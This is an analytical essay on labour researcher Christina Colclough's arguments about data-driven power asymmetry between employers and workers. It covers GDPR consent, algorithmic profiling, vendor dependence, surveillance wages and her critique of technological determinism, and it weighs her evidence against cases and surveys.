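# Christina Colclough on power asymmetry and workers' data in the digital economy

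## Who Christina Colclough is and what she argues

Christina J. Colclough is a labour researcher and former trade union official who advises unions and governments on digital technology at work. Her central claim is that data and artificial intelligence (AI) give employers and technology firms still more power relative to workers, an imbalance she calls a power asymmetry. The firms collect data about workers, draw conclusions from it and profit from it, while workers can seldom see what the firms hold. She also rejects the idea that technology alone determines the future of work.

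Colclough came to the subject through industrial relations. From 2001 to the end of 2007 she worked at FAOS, the employment relations research centre at the University of Copenhagen, where she coordinated two research projects before starting a doctorate. According to FAOS's profile *Christina Jayne Colclough*, she was later general secretary of the Nordic Financial Unions, head of EU affairs at UNI Europa, and then global lead on the future of work at UNI Global Union, a Swiss-based federation whose member unions represent more than 20 million service workers. There she also led the Young Workers Lab, whose team built WeClock, an app workers use to record their own working conditions.

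In an interview on the podcast Pondering AI, *Keeping Work Human with Dr. Christina Colclough*, Colclough says that in 2017 she wrote what became the union movement's first principles on workers' data rights and the ethics of AI. FAOS also credits her with them, though UNI published both texts under its own name. UNI's web pages for *10 Principles for Workers’ Data Rights and Privacy* (2017) and *10 Principles for Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2017) confirm the year. Both are dated 11.02.17, which most Europeans would read as 11 February but almost certainly means 2 November. The data principles cite an opinion that EU regulators adopted only in June 2017, and Roger Clarke, who compared 22 sets of AI principles, dates UNI's to December.

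Colclough later left the union movement and founded The Why Not Lab, a consultancy. According to Social Europe's author profile *Christina Colclough*, it works exclusively for "progressive organisations, trade unions, public services and governments". She is therefore an advocate, and her clients are on one side of the argument. In 2025 she worked with Public Services International, a global federation of public sector unions, and the German foundation Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung (FES) on a training guide, *The Data Lifecycle at Work* (2025). That year's programme for the Internet Governance Forum (IGF) lists her as a speaker at the workshop *Co-governing the digitalisation of work* (2025), which presented a guide she had helped three Norwegian unions write. In November 2025 she and Hannah Johnston, a professor of human resources management at York University in Toronto, published a chapter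 on public procurement in *Algorithmic Rule*, edited by Vinge and Fjaestad (2025). FEPS, the think tank that published the book, also lists her on its page *Christina Colclough* at an event in Brussels on 5 November 2025.

### Three terms

Datafication means recording work and workers' behaviour as data that software can analyse. A supervisor might once have noticed that a clerk typed slowly or that a driver took a long lunch. Now a device can keep a lasting record of every keystroke and every stop.

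Algorithmic management is the use of software to hire, schedule, monitor, evaluate or dismiss workers, or to help managers do so. Examples range from a program that filters job applications to one that plans a warehouse picker's route. Vinge and Fjaestad describe systems that combine data on a worker's location, body temperature, keystrokes, emails and meetings to direct and allocate work.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main law on personal data, in force since 2018. An organisation needs a legal ground to handle such data. These grounds include the person's consent, the need to perform a contract, a legal duty, and the organisation's own "legitimate interests". People can ask what data an organisation holds on them, have mistakes corrected and, in some circumstances, have the data deleted.

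### The argument in steps

The fullest statement of the argument is the 2020 essay by Colclough, *Towards Workers’ Data Collectives*. Taken apart, it runs like this:

1. Firms collect data on workers. They gather it through monitoring tools and hiring software, and demand for such tools rose when the Covid-19 pandemic sent people home to work.
2. Firms draw conclusions from the data. Software sorts people into profiles and assigns them probabilities, for example of being productive. Colclough calls these conclusions inferences.
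3. The conclusions affect who gets hired, when people work, what they earn, and whom the firm promotes or dismisses.
4. Workers mostly cannot see or contest any of this. Very few collective agreements deal with data, and some countries, Australia and Thailand among them, leave employees out of their data protection laws.
5. So the gap in power grows. The company knows, or thinks it knows, things about a worker that can change that worker's life, and the worker has little means of answering.

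Few people dispute that employers now collect a great deal of data. It is harder to establish how much they rely on it to make decisions, and the essay's evidence on this is uneven. Colclough cites an estimate that 98 percent of Fortune 500 companies use applicant tracking systems. The estimate comes from Jobscan, a company that sells help with getting past those systems. It also doesn't measure how often software rejects applicants, since an applicant tracking system may do little more than store and sort applications.

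A case in the Internet Health Report, a Mozilla publication that also quotes Colclough, fits the steps better. James Farrar, who drove for Uber in London, discovered in his legal exchanges with the company that it kept a profile of him with tags such as "missed eta" and "negative attitude". He got these tags for refusing jobs he thought unprofitable and for asking for an airport parking fee back. Nobody had told him about the profile. He suspected that it influenced how much work the app offered him, but he could not show that it did. This is roughly Colclough's complaint, but it also limits her evidence, because people who cannot see a system cannot easily prove that it harmed them. The size of the harm therefore remains uncertain.

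Her claim that workers have "few, if any, rights" over such data is too sweeping for Europe, where the GDPR covers employees as well as consumers. She is more careful in the Pondering AI interview, where she says that the GDPR already requires employers to be open about the data they process, but workers keep telling her they do not know which digital tools their employer uses. The problem in Europe is therefore largely enforcement, whereas countries that exempt employee data lack the legal protection itself.

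Colclough's argument also has a small gap before its conclusion. Employers have long kept files on their staff, and more data does not necessarily give them more power. A log of working hours can show unpaid overtime as well as long lunches. Her conclusion depends on a premise she more or less takes for granted, that the firm decides who may see the log and for what purpose. That premise is reasonable for most workplaces, and the conclusion follows from it. It also makes control of the data matter more than the amount, which is why her remedies aim at control.

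### Why she does not accept consent

Colclough thinks workers' consent to the processing of their data, whether they sign a contract or tick a box, is worth very little, because a person whose job depends directly or indirectly on saying yes has no real option of saying no. UNI Global Union's 2017 *Top 10 Principles for Workers’ Data Privacy and Protection* likewise states that consent "cannot, and should not, be the legal basis of data processing at ...".

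This argument is hard to fault as a point about bargaining power, but it goes too far as a reading of the law. In the 2020 essay, Colclough writes that "the GDPR clearly states" that informed consent should not be a legal basis for processing employee data, given the power asymmetry. She gives two references. One is a 2001 opinion by European regulators, which cannot show what the GDPR states because it is some fifteen years older. The other is recital 43, part of the law's explanatory preamble. The text on GDPR.eu's *Recital 43 Freely given consent* excludes consent "in a specific case where there is a clear imbalance" between the person and the organisation, "in particular where the controller is a public authority". It does not mention employers, and "specific case" suggests a judgement based on the circumstances rather than a general ban.

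The regulators' guidance on employment is much closer to her position. In Opinion 2/2017, the Article 29 Working Party (WP29), then the joint body of EU data protection authorities, wrote that employees are "seldom in a position to freely give, refuse or revoke consent", so employers must find another legal ground "unless in exceptional situations". UNI's principles list this opinion among their sources but omit the exception. In *Greek data protection authority fines PwC over unlawful processing of employee data*, the law firm Birketts writes that EU and British regulators, in later guidance, also treat an employee's consent as usually not free but do not forbid employers to rely on it. An employee could freely consent, for example, to appear in a firm's promotional film if she lost nothing by declining.

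Some authorities are stricter. JD Supra's *The Hellenic DPA has issued an opinion regarding the appropriate legal basis* summarises the Greek regulator's view that consent in employment "cannot be regarded as freely given" because of the clear imbalance between the parties. Colclough could cite that almost word for word. So a fair correction would be that EU regulators presume an employee's consent to be invalid, with rare exceptions, while the GDPR itself sets no such rule for employers. Colclough's later language is looser. The 2025 guide she helped to write refers to workers who "may consent to some uses of their data" and object to others, though this probably means consent in the everyday sense and not as a legal ground.

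The correction matters less than the fact that an employer that cannot rely on consent can usually use another legal ground, such as its legitimate interests, which does not require the worker's agreement. Winning the argument about consent would therefore not, by itself, stop much monitoring in Europe. It does more in countries where, as Colclough notes, the law lets employers process data once employees have given informed consent. Elsewhere, the argument mainly helps support her main proposal, that workers should settle these terms collectively through their unions.

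### The vendor as a third party

Most employers do not write their own software. In the Pondering AI interview, Colclough says that the developers and vendors of workplace systems have become a "third bedfellow" in the relation between labour and management. She says that outside suppliers provide between 90 and 96 percent of the AI systems in companies, but adds that a firm estimate is very hard to make and that she is repeating what people "who have a good idea" have told her. The categories are also blurry, since a company that builds its own scheduling tool on top of a vendor's model could count either way. It is plausible that most systems are bought, but the exact figure is not reliable.

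She is more interested in what happens after the purchase. Senior management decides to buy a system, perhaps because a competitor has it or a consultant was persuasive. The IT department picks the product, and human resources then uses it, for example in hiring. Someone should check whether the system suits the workplace, what instructions it runs on and whether it has begun to learn the wrong things, but each layer of management can assume that this is another layer's job. Colclough calls this "managerial fuzz". One chief executive told her that managers had no time to learn how to govern such tools because the company introduced a new one every four months on average. In *Workers’ rights*, an earlier article for Social Europe, she wrote that management often doesn't know the details of its own systems and fails to understand their risks. Her evidence is what she hears in her consulting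 and union work. She offers no survey, so it is hard to say how common managerial fuzz is.

If she is right about this, though, the original picture needs adjusting. An employer that does not understand its hiring software hardly "knows" more about the applicants in the way step five suggests. It may also be unable to change the software. The Internet Health Report notes that managers may have only limited rights to alter a proprietary system. The employer still has the authority to reject or dismiss someone because of a score that nobody there can explain. This may well be worse for the worker than facing a well-informed boss, since there is no one to argue with. The vendor has the knowledge, and often the data. Colclough accepts this, and speaks of developers' power over "the deploying companies, as well as the workers".

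Employers and workers would then have a common interest in getting better terms from suppliers. Colclough expects that to come more easily in some countries than in others. In her interviews as a researcher, workers and shop stewards in Britain, France and the United States called management "they", while those in Scandinavia, Germany and the Netherlands tended to say "we". Even there, the common interest has limits, because a system that squeezes more work out of each shift may suit both the vendor and the employer.

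Dependence on vendors also makes it harder to say who should answer for harm. Colclough wants the law to hold the company that deploys a system responsible for its results. Workers would then know whom to complain to, and employers would have a reason to ask questions before they buy. But employers would also be liable for software they may be unable to inspect. In their chapter in *Algorithmic Rule*, Colclough and Johnston propose using the purchase contract to address this problem in public services. The buyer would insist on access to the data and programming, joint control of the data, and a ban on the supplier reusing the data, for instance to train its own language models. If workers or the public alleged harm, the supplier and the public body would have to show that the system worked as intended and within the law.

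It is unclear how many buyers could obtain such terms. Public procurement in the EU comes to about €2 trillion a year, which should give governments some leverage. Yet Colclough and Johnston themselves report that the European Commission gave Amazon Web Services a €500 million cloud contract months after the Commission's president had called for more investment in European technology. A private firm with two hundred employees will usually accept the standard contract.

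Two rival views recur in disputes over her work. One is that data about workers mostly serves efficiency and fairer decisions, by matching people with jobs better and faster. The staffing industry's World Employment Confederation (WEC) puts forward this view, as it applies to job matching, in its *Code of Ethical Principles in the use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The other is that Colclough identifies the problem correctly but proposes the wrong remedy, because rights over data do not change the employer's power to decide what work people do, how fast and for how much.

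## Inferences about workers, and who profits from their data

The tags on James Farrar's Uber profile described things he had done, but Colclough also claims that workers can lose out because of data about other people. Colclough and Barria (2021) make this point under the heading "It's Not Just About You" in *Our Digital Future*, a training guide for Public Services International's unions in Asia and the Pacific. They are responding to workers who have done nothing wrong and so don't care who takes their data. Software combines those workers' records with others to estimate how similar people will behave, and one of those people may lose a job because of the estimate.

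This is possible through inference, in which software searches past records for traits that tend to go with an outcome, such as quitting, and applies the pattern to someone whose outcome nobody knows yet. Profiling means sorting people into types on this basis. Rachel Douglas-Jones, who cites Colclough in an essay for the IT University of Copenhagen, points out that data about you is used to draw conclusions about other people, and their data is used to draw conclusions about you. Data & Society's *Challenging Worker Datafication* (2023) calls employers' inferences about productivity and future behaviour "at times speculative".

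In one of Colclough and Barria's hypothetical examples, a profiling system has found that people consider women more trustworthy homecare workers than men, and that male homecare workers asked to work early hours will probably find another job. A man who applies for an early-morning post is therefore unlikely to get an interview, even though nobody has looked at how he works.

Another example is a rule in a worker evaluation system: if a worker shares 80 percent of the features of a group the firm has already labelled less productive, and is a union member, "then fire immediately". The rule is deliberately crude and combines two wrongs. Employers victimised union members long before they had software. The 80 percent clause is newer, and it leaves out the worker's own output, so even the fastest person on the shift could lose her job.

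A person wrote that rule, so someone could in principle read it and object. Machine learning software finds its own patterns in the data, so there may be no such rule to read. In the guide's example, an employer rejects an applicant, Mary, because she wanted the job mainly as a way into a different one. The employer records this, and the software starts to look for signs of "loyalty" in later applicants.

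### A worked example

In an invented example, a homecare provider has hired 200 men and 200 women for early shifts. Within six months, 60 of the men (30 percent) and 30 of the women (15 percent) left. The provider now rejects any applicant from a group in which 20 percent or more left that early. It therefore rejects every new male applicant, even though 70 percent of the men it hired stayed at least six months.

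Suppose one of the men who left asks the provider to delete his record, and it does so and recalculates the rate.

| Men's records in the system | Left early / hired | Rate | Next male applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 60 / 200 | 30.0% | Rejected |
| All but one man who left | 59 / 199 | 29.6% | Rejected |
| All but one man who stayed | 60 / 199 | 30.2% | Rejected |
| All but 26 men who left | 34 / 174 | 19.5% | Considered |

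One deletion would not be enough to bring the rate under the cut-off. That would take deletions by 26 of the 60 leavers, acting separately and for no benefit to themselves. If a man who had stayed deleted his record on principle, he would make things slightly worse for the next applicant, because the share of leavers in the remaining data would rise.

The new applicant can do even less. He can ask to see his data and correct it, but it correctly describes him as a man applying for early shifts, and the rate is accurate too. He has a reason to want records deleted from the pool, but none of them are his, and the people who could have them deleted have no reason to bother. An individual right over personal data does little against this kind of harm, which is the best argument for Colclough's view that workers need rights as a group.

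The rule is also hard to correct, because once the provider stops hiring men for early shifts, it collects no new evidence about them. The 30 percent figure stays the same even if the men left because of a bad supervisor who has since retired.

Discrimination law in many countries would already give a claim to an applicant rejected because of their sex. But the guide's hypothetical hiring software links loyalty to postcode and education as well as gender. If the provider used the same calculation to reject people from one postcode, they would usually have a weaker legal case.

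### Who sees a job advertisement

Both the guide and Colclough's 2020 essay cite research on Facebook as evidence. In *Discrimination through optimization* (2019), Ali, Korolova and colleagues tested whether Facebook would show job advertisements to a skewed audience when the advertiser had not asked for one. They advertised 11 kinds of job, from lumberjack to nurse, and ran each advertisement with five different pictures: a white man, a white woman, a Black man, a Black woman, and a scene with no people. All 55 versions ran for 24 hours with the same target audience and bidding strategy.

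The audiences were very different. Lumber advertisements went to an audience that was over 90 percent male and over 70 percent white, while janitor advertisements went to one that was over 65 percent female and over 75 percent Black. In the most extreme cases, supermarket cashier advertisements reached an audience that was 85 percent women, and taxi advertisements reached one that was 75 percent Black.

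Ali and colleagues tested whether Facebook's software showed lumber jobs to more men because men clicked on them more. They took pictures that would stereotypically interest men or women and made them 98 percent transparent, so that users saw only a white square. Across all US users, the invisible "male" pictures still went to an audience that was about 58 percent men, compared with about 44 percent for the "female" ones. Users could not tell these advertisements apart, so their reactions cannot explain the gap. Facebook was very probably classifying the pictures automatically and predicting who would find them relevant before anyone had responded.

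The experiment by Ali and colleagues is good evidence that a platform's predictions can skew who hears about a job. Colclough claims a little more than it shows when she writes that Facebook's algorithm often decides whether you are "a likely candidate". The software was predicting interest in an advertisement rather than ability to do the job. The experiment also measured who saw the advertisements, not who applied or got hired, and Ali and colleagues say their results cover only their own advertisements.

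The numbers are now dated, and some of the rules have since changed. Under a US settlement, Facebook agreed to stop advertisers from targeting job, housing and credit advertisements by age, gender and certain kinds of location. That restricted advertisers' choices, but Ali and colleagues had found skewed delivery even without such targeting. According to MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model*, a later US settlement did require a new system for delivering housing advertisements.

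The campaign group Global Witness ran its own tests in the Netherlands, France, India, Ireland, the United Kingdom and South Africa. Facebook showed mechanic jobs mostly to men and preschool teaching jobs mostly to women, according to the CNN report on KVIA. Dotto (2025), in *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules*, reported that the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights decided on 18 February 2025 that the algorithm reinforced gender stereotypes and that Meta, Facebook's owner, should have monitored and adjusted it. France's rights watchdog reached a similar conclusion on 10 October, calling the system indirect discrimination based on sex. Meta rejected that ruling, according to Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025). The general finding has therefore held up for gender, at least outside the United States,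 but the 2019 percentages should not be quoted as current.

### Profiling on the job and in pay

Recent evidence on what employers do with profiles after hiring is more testimony than measurement. In *As workplace surveillance grows, experts say it's good to know the ways* (Bussewitz, 2026), Wilneida Negrón of Coworker, a nonprofit that helps workers organise, said that employers can now build "dossiers" and use them to punish workers or try to predict their behaviour. She added that the more intrusive tools tend to be tested on the workers with the least power in the labour market.

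The pay practice closest to Colclough's argument is "surveillance wages", in which an employer uses predictive analytics to estimate the lowest pay a worker would accept. If people with a similar profile have taken shifts at a low rate, the next person may be offered only that rate, so other people's data again shapes someone's chances. Lansing (2026) describes the practice in *Are You Sure You’re Not Being Surveilled At Work?*. The article discusses *Bossware Comes to California*, a report by research and labour organisations that draws on the experience of 25 workers. Testimony from 25 people can establish that employers use a tool, but not how common the tool is or how much it reduces pay.

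NELP's *When Bossware Manages Workers* (2025), a report from an American workers' rights group, also lists exploitative pay and discrimination among the harms of such software. But NELP's *New report details employers' harmful use of digital surveillance* calls the extent of its use difficult to quantify. Colclough's account of how profiling can hurt workers is therefore well supported, but the scale of that profiling is mostly unknown. California has already restricted one detail of her imagined firing rule by banning employers from using AI to discipline or fire people without human oversight.

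### How firms gain

Employers get more than profiles from the data. McCann and Cruz-Santiago's definition of labour datafication, in *Labour/data justice*, includes any use of data that "extracts additional value from workers". The most direct way to do that is to control the work more closely. Lannie Duong, a pharmacist, told Bussewitz that her employer counted the minutes of every call and appointment and asked in evaluations why she took so long. She often worked through interpreters with patients who spoke little English. The clinic would gain from fitting more appointments into each day, whatever the effect on her or the patients.

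According to KESQ's *Your boss is watching you* (2026), Burger King is introducing another form of control, a headset chatbot called Patty that tracks whether cashiers leave out "please" and "thank you". It also alerts staff when a soda fountain is running low, which few cashiers would mind. When employers claim that such tools are efficient, Colclough and Barria ask "efficient for what? For who?" and demand that the employers prove it.

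Firms could also sell the data, though Colclough is more tentative about this than her tone suggests. The guide asks, "Does the employer sell datasets to the many data brokers out there?" and Colclough asks much the same question in the 2020 essay. The essay later treats it as established that workers' data "can be" sold, which is true but doesn't show that anyone sells it. The guide refers to a "rapidly growing trade" in datasets and inferences but gives no figure. The essay calls predictive analytics a "multi-billion dollar" sector, but that sector covers far more than data about workers.

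Researchers have since documented something close to what she suspected. A team from Northeastern University and other institutions signed up to nine workplace monitoring platforms as an employer, logged in as a worker, and captured the data that the websites and apps sent. HR Grapevine's *'Bossware'* (2026) covered the results in May. All nine platforms shared workers' names, email addresses and employers with outside companies. The team counted 121 instances of this, and the recipients included Google, Facebook and Microsoft. Information about online activity, such as web pages visited, went to 145 outside domains. Northeastern Global News names CVS Pharmacy and Dunkin' among the companies that use the platforms.

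The test shows that data was shared, but not that it was sold, since no price was recorded. Some of the recipients have routine functions. For example, one of the 145 domains belongs to Stripe, which processes payments. The platforms sent the data, possibly without the employers' knowledge. The test therefore doesn't answer Colclough's question about employers who sell datasets as a sideline, but it shows that her broader worry about workers' data leaving the workplace without their knowledge was justified.

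In public services, the employer itself may lose the data. In their guide, Colclough and Barria argue that rules on outsourcing rarely mention data, so the contractor keeps whatever it collects and infers while doing the job. If a city hires a company to run its homecare, then after five years the company will know how long each kind of visit takes, which routes work and which clients need more help, and the city may know none of it. The city will then struggle to judge the company's next bid, let alone take the service back. Colclough and Barria demand at least joint control of the data, which Colclough and Johnston later wanted in purchase contracts. The guide's claim that procurement rules "across the world" have this gap is very broad, and it includes no survey of those rules. But its account of how contractors end up with the data is convincing, and it implies that public employers lose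 out along with their workers.

### Is labour becoming a commodity?

Colclough calls all this commodification, meaning that firms turn workers, or data about them, into something to price and trade. She appeals to the founding principles of the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency for labour standards. The 1919 Treaty of Versailles, which created the ILO, declared that "labour should not be regarded merely as a commodity or article of commerce". The ILO's 1944 Declaration of Philadelphia shortened this to "Labour is not a commodity". In light of these principles, Colclough and Barria call the failure to protect workers' data "nothing less than a governmental failure".

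The older wording seems more useful. Every employment contract puts a price on labour, so the objection must be to treating it as only a thing with a price. By that test, selling a file of email addresses is more a privacy problem than a breach of the ILO principle. Surveillance wages are much closer to a breach. The guide mentions software that predicts "the price of labour" from gender, age, education, location and the supply of similar workers, roughly as a trader would value goods.

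In her 2020 essay, Colclough allows that a Workers' Data Collective, the body through which she wants workers to pool their data, might sell datasets for its members' benefit if its statutes permit. She seems to object less to the sale of data than to who decides on it and who keeps the money.

### Workers recorded to train AI

A more recent example, not Colclough's own, is relevant to her claim. In April 2026 Meta announced the Model Capability Initiative, a programme to record what its employees typed and clicked and train AI models on the data. Meta argued that models meant to help people use computers need real examples of people using them, and said the data was "not used for any other purpose". More than 1,500 people signed a workers' petition against the programme. Citing a BBC story, Toohey (2026) reported in *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt* that by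 early June the company was letting staff pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time or ask for an exemption.

Later that month, Meta paused the programme because the recorded data had become visible across the company, according to TechSpot's *Meta hits pause on AI training project after employee data became visible* (2026). In September, Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026) described the programme as suspended after the protests and the leak.

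This is the clearest case so far of an employer treating the record of work as a product separate from the work. Mercor, a start-up that sells training data to AI companies, offers a rough market price for something similar. It pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). That is about $133 each per day. The comparison is loose, because Mercor's contractors do work made to order, while a keystroke log is a by-product of a job that already pays a salary. Still, it suggests that records of skilled people at work can be valuable.

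The case also does not entirely fit Colclough's picture of powerless workers, because Meta's staff found out about the programme, organised against it and won concessions. But they are unusually hard to replace, and a warehouse picker on an agency contract could not count on the same result.

A California bill, AB 2027, would stop employers and their vendors from using a worker's personal information to train AI to replicate or replace that worker's job, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Unions sponsored the bill, and trade associations opposed it. It is not among the four new California laws that Lansing listed in October.

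### The employers' case and the question of purpose

Employers have decent arguments for collecting data on their staff. A lone night worker may be glad that someone knows where she is, and a firm that can predict busy hours can publish its rota earlier. *Workplace Surveillance and Insider Threat Risk Management* (2026) argues that organisations need focused monitoring to catch insiders who pose a real risk, though it also reviews cases where monitoring went beyond its stated purpose. Negrón, a critic, told Bussewitz that many employers use these tools openly and involve employee boards in reviewing them.

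Software may also be less arbitrary than a supervisor. A manager who privately thinks men are unreliable on early shifts can turn them all away and leave no trace. The 20 percent rule in the invented example does the same thing, but someone can find it, test it and argue about it. Ali and colleagues could audit Facebook because they could run the same advertisement many times and compare the results. But this argument only works if the employer lets someone examine the software.

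One homecare worker's attendance record is worth almost nothing by itself, which is also why deleting a single record was pointless. It becomes useful when the provider combines it with 399 others, pays for the software and acts on the result, so the provider can fairly claim to have created most of the value. But it doesn't follow that the employer should keep all the gains, since the records and the software are worthless without each other. How to divide the proceeds is a matter for bargaining, and a worker who bargains alone over one record has almost nothing to withhold.

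Colclough wants employers to state what each system is for; she does not call for an end to data collection. The guide gives unions questions to put to management about a system's purpose, who has access to the data, and what happens when the system fails. Many acceptable uses can be told from bad ones by their stated purpose. Edward Halle, a privacy and AI compliance manager, told Bussewitz that a telehealth nurse needs a camera to do the job, while a productivity webcam on an ordinary desk "almost certainly isn't" part of the job. AB 2027 would write a strict version of this purpose test into law, according to LegiList's *AB 2027* (2026), by limiting employers to the data they strictly need to administer the employment relationship.

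Purpose limits work best against reuse, such as when a clinic's appointment log ends up with an advertising company. They do less when the purpose itself is the problem. Meta stated its purpose plainly, and much of the anger was about that purpose. A limit would not help the male homecare applicant either, since keeping staff turnover down is a good reason to study attendance records and the provider used them for nothing else. The guide's question about how management checks its systems for discrimination matters more for him. A provider that had to answer it would at least discover that its rule rejects every man to avoid the 30 percent who leave.

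## Whether technology decides the future of work

Asking an employer what a system is for only makes sense if the employer could have chosen differently. Colclough thinks much of the public debate assumes that nobody has a choice. In their 2021 training guide, Colclough and Barria complain that people discuss job losses and other effects of digitalisation as if they were "happening to us. Not by us". They call this digital determinism and say it involves taking for granted that digital technologies are good, needed and wanted.

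Technological determinism is the view that technology develops by its own logic and that society can only adapt. Joyce, Umney and colleagues (2023), in *New social relations of digital technology and the future of work*, borrow a definition that splits it into two claims. The first is that something, perhaps a technical logic or an "economic imperative", fixes the direction of technical change in advance. The second is that technology then necessarily affects work in certain ways. A person can accept either claim without the other.

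Neither claim implies that technology is good. Joyce and colleagues point out that people who predict mass unemployment and people who predict a life of leisure can be equally determinist. Colclough and Barria's definition therefore treats two groups of opponents as one, those who think nobody can stop the technology and those who are selling it. They are often the same people, but their arguments need different answers, because showing that a tool is bad does not show that anyone is free to refuse it.

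### The myths

Colclough and Barria list eight myths about digitalisation, five of which concern technological determinism. One of these, "The Robots Are Coming", is the belief that technological change is inevitable. They reply that unless people demand regulation, the disruption will be left to some of the world's most powerful companies. This is a good reason to want a choice, but it doesn't prove that people have one.

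Their survey of public services in Asia and the Pacific has better evidence. In Indonesia, smart electricity meters displaced meter readers and bill collectors. In New Zealand, city councils digitalised public libraries, aiming to add services while keeping face-to-face contact. In Nepal, a phone app for monitoring pregnant women in remote areas failed, partly because mobile networks were weak and power was unreliable, and partly because nobody had properly involved the health workers who were to use it. These are brief anecdotes about different technologies, so they can't isolate the effect of anyone's choices, but they suggest that the decision to digitalise a service does not fully determine what happens to its staff.

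Colclough and Barria call the myth that science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) skills are the answer a "dangerous reduction" of a change that also affects rights and the social contract, and they argue that technical skills cannot stand alone without the humanities. The myth has since become harder to defend. Palmer (2026) reports in *AI Created Recession-Like Job Market for Some New Grads* that computer science graduates were among those for whom generative AI had made the 2026 job market as tough as a major recession. In *Envisioning the Future of Work*, the economist David Spencer objects that economists who prescribe retraining overlook employers' power to use technology to take the skill out of a job. Unions have partly accepted the emphasis on skills too. Colclough and Barria report that most of the digital clauses and guidelines their affiliates were negotiating concerned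 training, consultation and, to a lesser extent, the right to disconnect.

Colclough uses her account of managerial fuzz to dispute another myth, that management understands its systems. The guide relies on the charitable inference that managers who had understood the risks would have fixed the systems much earlier. One of its cases is Australia's "robodebt" scheme, which used averaged annual income to bill almost 400,000 welfare recipients for money they did not owe. The government later said it would refund $720 million. Ignorance could explain such a failure, but it could also happen because officials knew about the problem and liked the savings.

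Employers and politicians also say that digitalisation creates more jobs than it destroys. Colclough and Barria reply that 1.3 billion people in Asia and the Pacific work informally, most of them without social protection or decent conditions, so the number of jobs is a poor measure of their quality. Their reply is fair, but they also cite a Deloitte forecast that automation is highly likely across the region's industries, which is the kind of prediction they object to when employers make it.

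Overall job growth may not help the workers who lose their jobs to automation. McKinsey's *Workforce in motion* (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that the US economy could create more jobs over the next decade than automation replaces, with much of the growth in better-paid work in healthcare, construction and management. It also estimates that about 11 million workers in declining occupations may have to change jobs. Only about one in seven of them could do so with little or no retraining, and roughly 85 percent of the growing jobs require a credential or certificate. An office clerk who loses her job can benefit from a nursing vacancy only if someone pays for her to qualify.

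### Why the story lasts

Colclough explains the appeal of determinism in the Pondering AI interview, which is undated but probably from 2023, since she discusses ChatGPT as a recent arrival. Consultancies promised executives productivity and efficiency, and executives who saw competitors buying the technology thought they had better buy it too. Few people could contest the promises because the systems were so complex, and problems such as climate change made everyone keen on new solutions. She says the result is "a truth that has become self-sustained".

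Most of this explains why people believe something without good evidence. Fear of competitors is different, because an executive who doubts the sales pitch may still have to buy the product if a rival can use it to undercut her. Colclough treats this fear as part of what needs debunking, while her opponents consider it the main reason that technology does decide the future of work.

When audiences call Colclough a Luddite, she thanks them for the compliment. She says the Luddites "actually wanted the technology" but wanted it to serve the people. The Luddites were English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s, and the history partly supports her. Knitters in Nottinghamshire had worked on frames for generations, and they attacked the frames of employers who used them to make shoddy goods and cut pay. Cloth finishers in Yorkshire attacked shearing frames because the frames replaced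 them, and they would have preferred to have none at all. There is little evidence for Colclough's further claim that the Luddites wanted to "build it up" again.

The government's response to the Luddites supports Colclough's argument better. In 1812 Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by death, so the law as well as the machinery decided who won. But the Luddites lost, and her defence of them leaves this out.

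### Digital technology and productivity

Colclough's main evidence against the promise of productivity is 2019 research by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. It found that productivity growth in member countries had fallen sharply over recent decades despite digitalisation. In the interview, she first says that productivity itself is declining, then corrects herself and says it is still rising, but more slowly.

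This doesn't show that the technology fails, because the OECD's graph would look the same whether technology had raised or lowered growth. Suppose productivity grew by 2 percent a year before firms digitalised and by 1 percent afterwards. If an ageing workforce and a shift towards services would otherwise have cut growth to 0.5 percent, digital technology added half a percentage point, but if growth would otherwise have been 1.5 percent, it took half a point away. The graph does count against the strongest sales pitch for digitalisation, that it reliably produces a visible boom.

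She makes a better argument in the guide, where she and Barria distinguish "system efficiencies" from "impact efficiencies". Software can process cases fast but get them wrong, and people then spend hours repairing the damage, as with Robodebt. But a list of failures doesn't show how the average system performs.

Spencer discusses an idea that would strengthen Colclough's case, the "so-so" technology described by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson. Such technology brings little or no gain in productivity, but firms may still want it. If a clerk handles a batch of calls for $20 and software handles it for $19, the owner saves $1 and the clerk loses $20 in pay. Employers could then adopt a lot of technology while national productivity hardly changed, and workers would have good reason to object.

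Recent survey evidence is consistent with this, but also with other explanations. For *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people in May and June 2026. About 80 percent said AI had improved their own productivity, but only 37 percent reported any effect on their organisation's operating profit. The profit figure was about the same as a year earlier, although the share of organisations scaling AI across the business had risen from 38 to 44 percent.

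Colclough could reasonably ask where the gains went. Some of them may not exist, since people are poor judges of their own productivity, and 72 percent of those who described how AI affected their own work were executives and senior managers. Running costs may have absorbed some of the rest, as one respondent in five said these costs were limiting their use of AI. Profit is also a poor measure of productivity, because competition can force a firm to pass its savings on to customers. The flat number is a bit more believable because McKinsey sells advice on AI and had little to gain from reporting it.

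Another result from the survey by Tinkoff and colleagues better supports her case against determinism. About 6 percent of respondents said that AI accounted for at least 5 percent of operating profit and had brought significant value. Nearly three-quarters of this group had fundamentally redesigned how work was done, compared with a quarter of the others. This is only a correlation, and well-run firms may be better both at redesigning work and at profiting from AI. But the same pattern would also be expected if results depended on how a firm organises work as well as on the technology it buys.

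### When competitors force the choice

The best case against Colclough does not need technology to have a will of its own. Imagine two insurers with 100 claims clerks each. One replaces half its clerks with software and cuts its premiums. The other loses customers until it does the same. Both end up with 50 clerks and roughly the profit they started with, and their customers pay less. Both boards might have preferred to leave things alone, but neither could do so without losing the business. (In McKinsey's survey, both would truthfully report no effect on profit.)

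Governments face a similar problem, because a country that restricts a useful technology may lose work to one that does not. If the technology matters for defence, the country may also weaken its military position. Colclough replies that some of the most regulated economies are also the most innovative, but that correlation may exist only because rich countries can afford both regulation and research.

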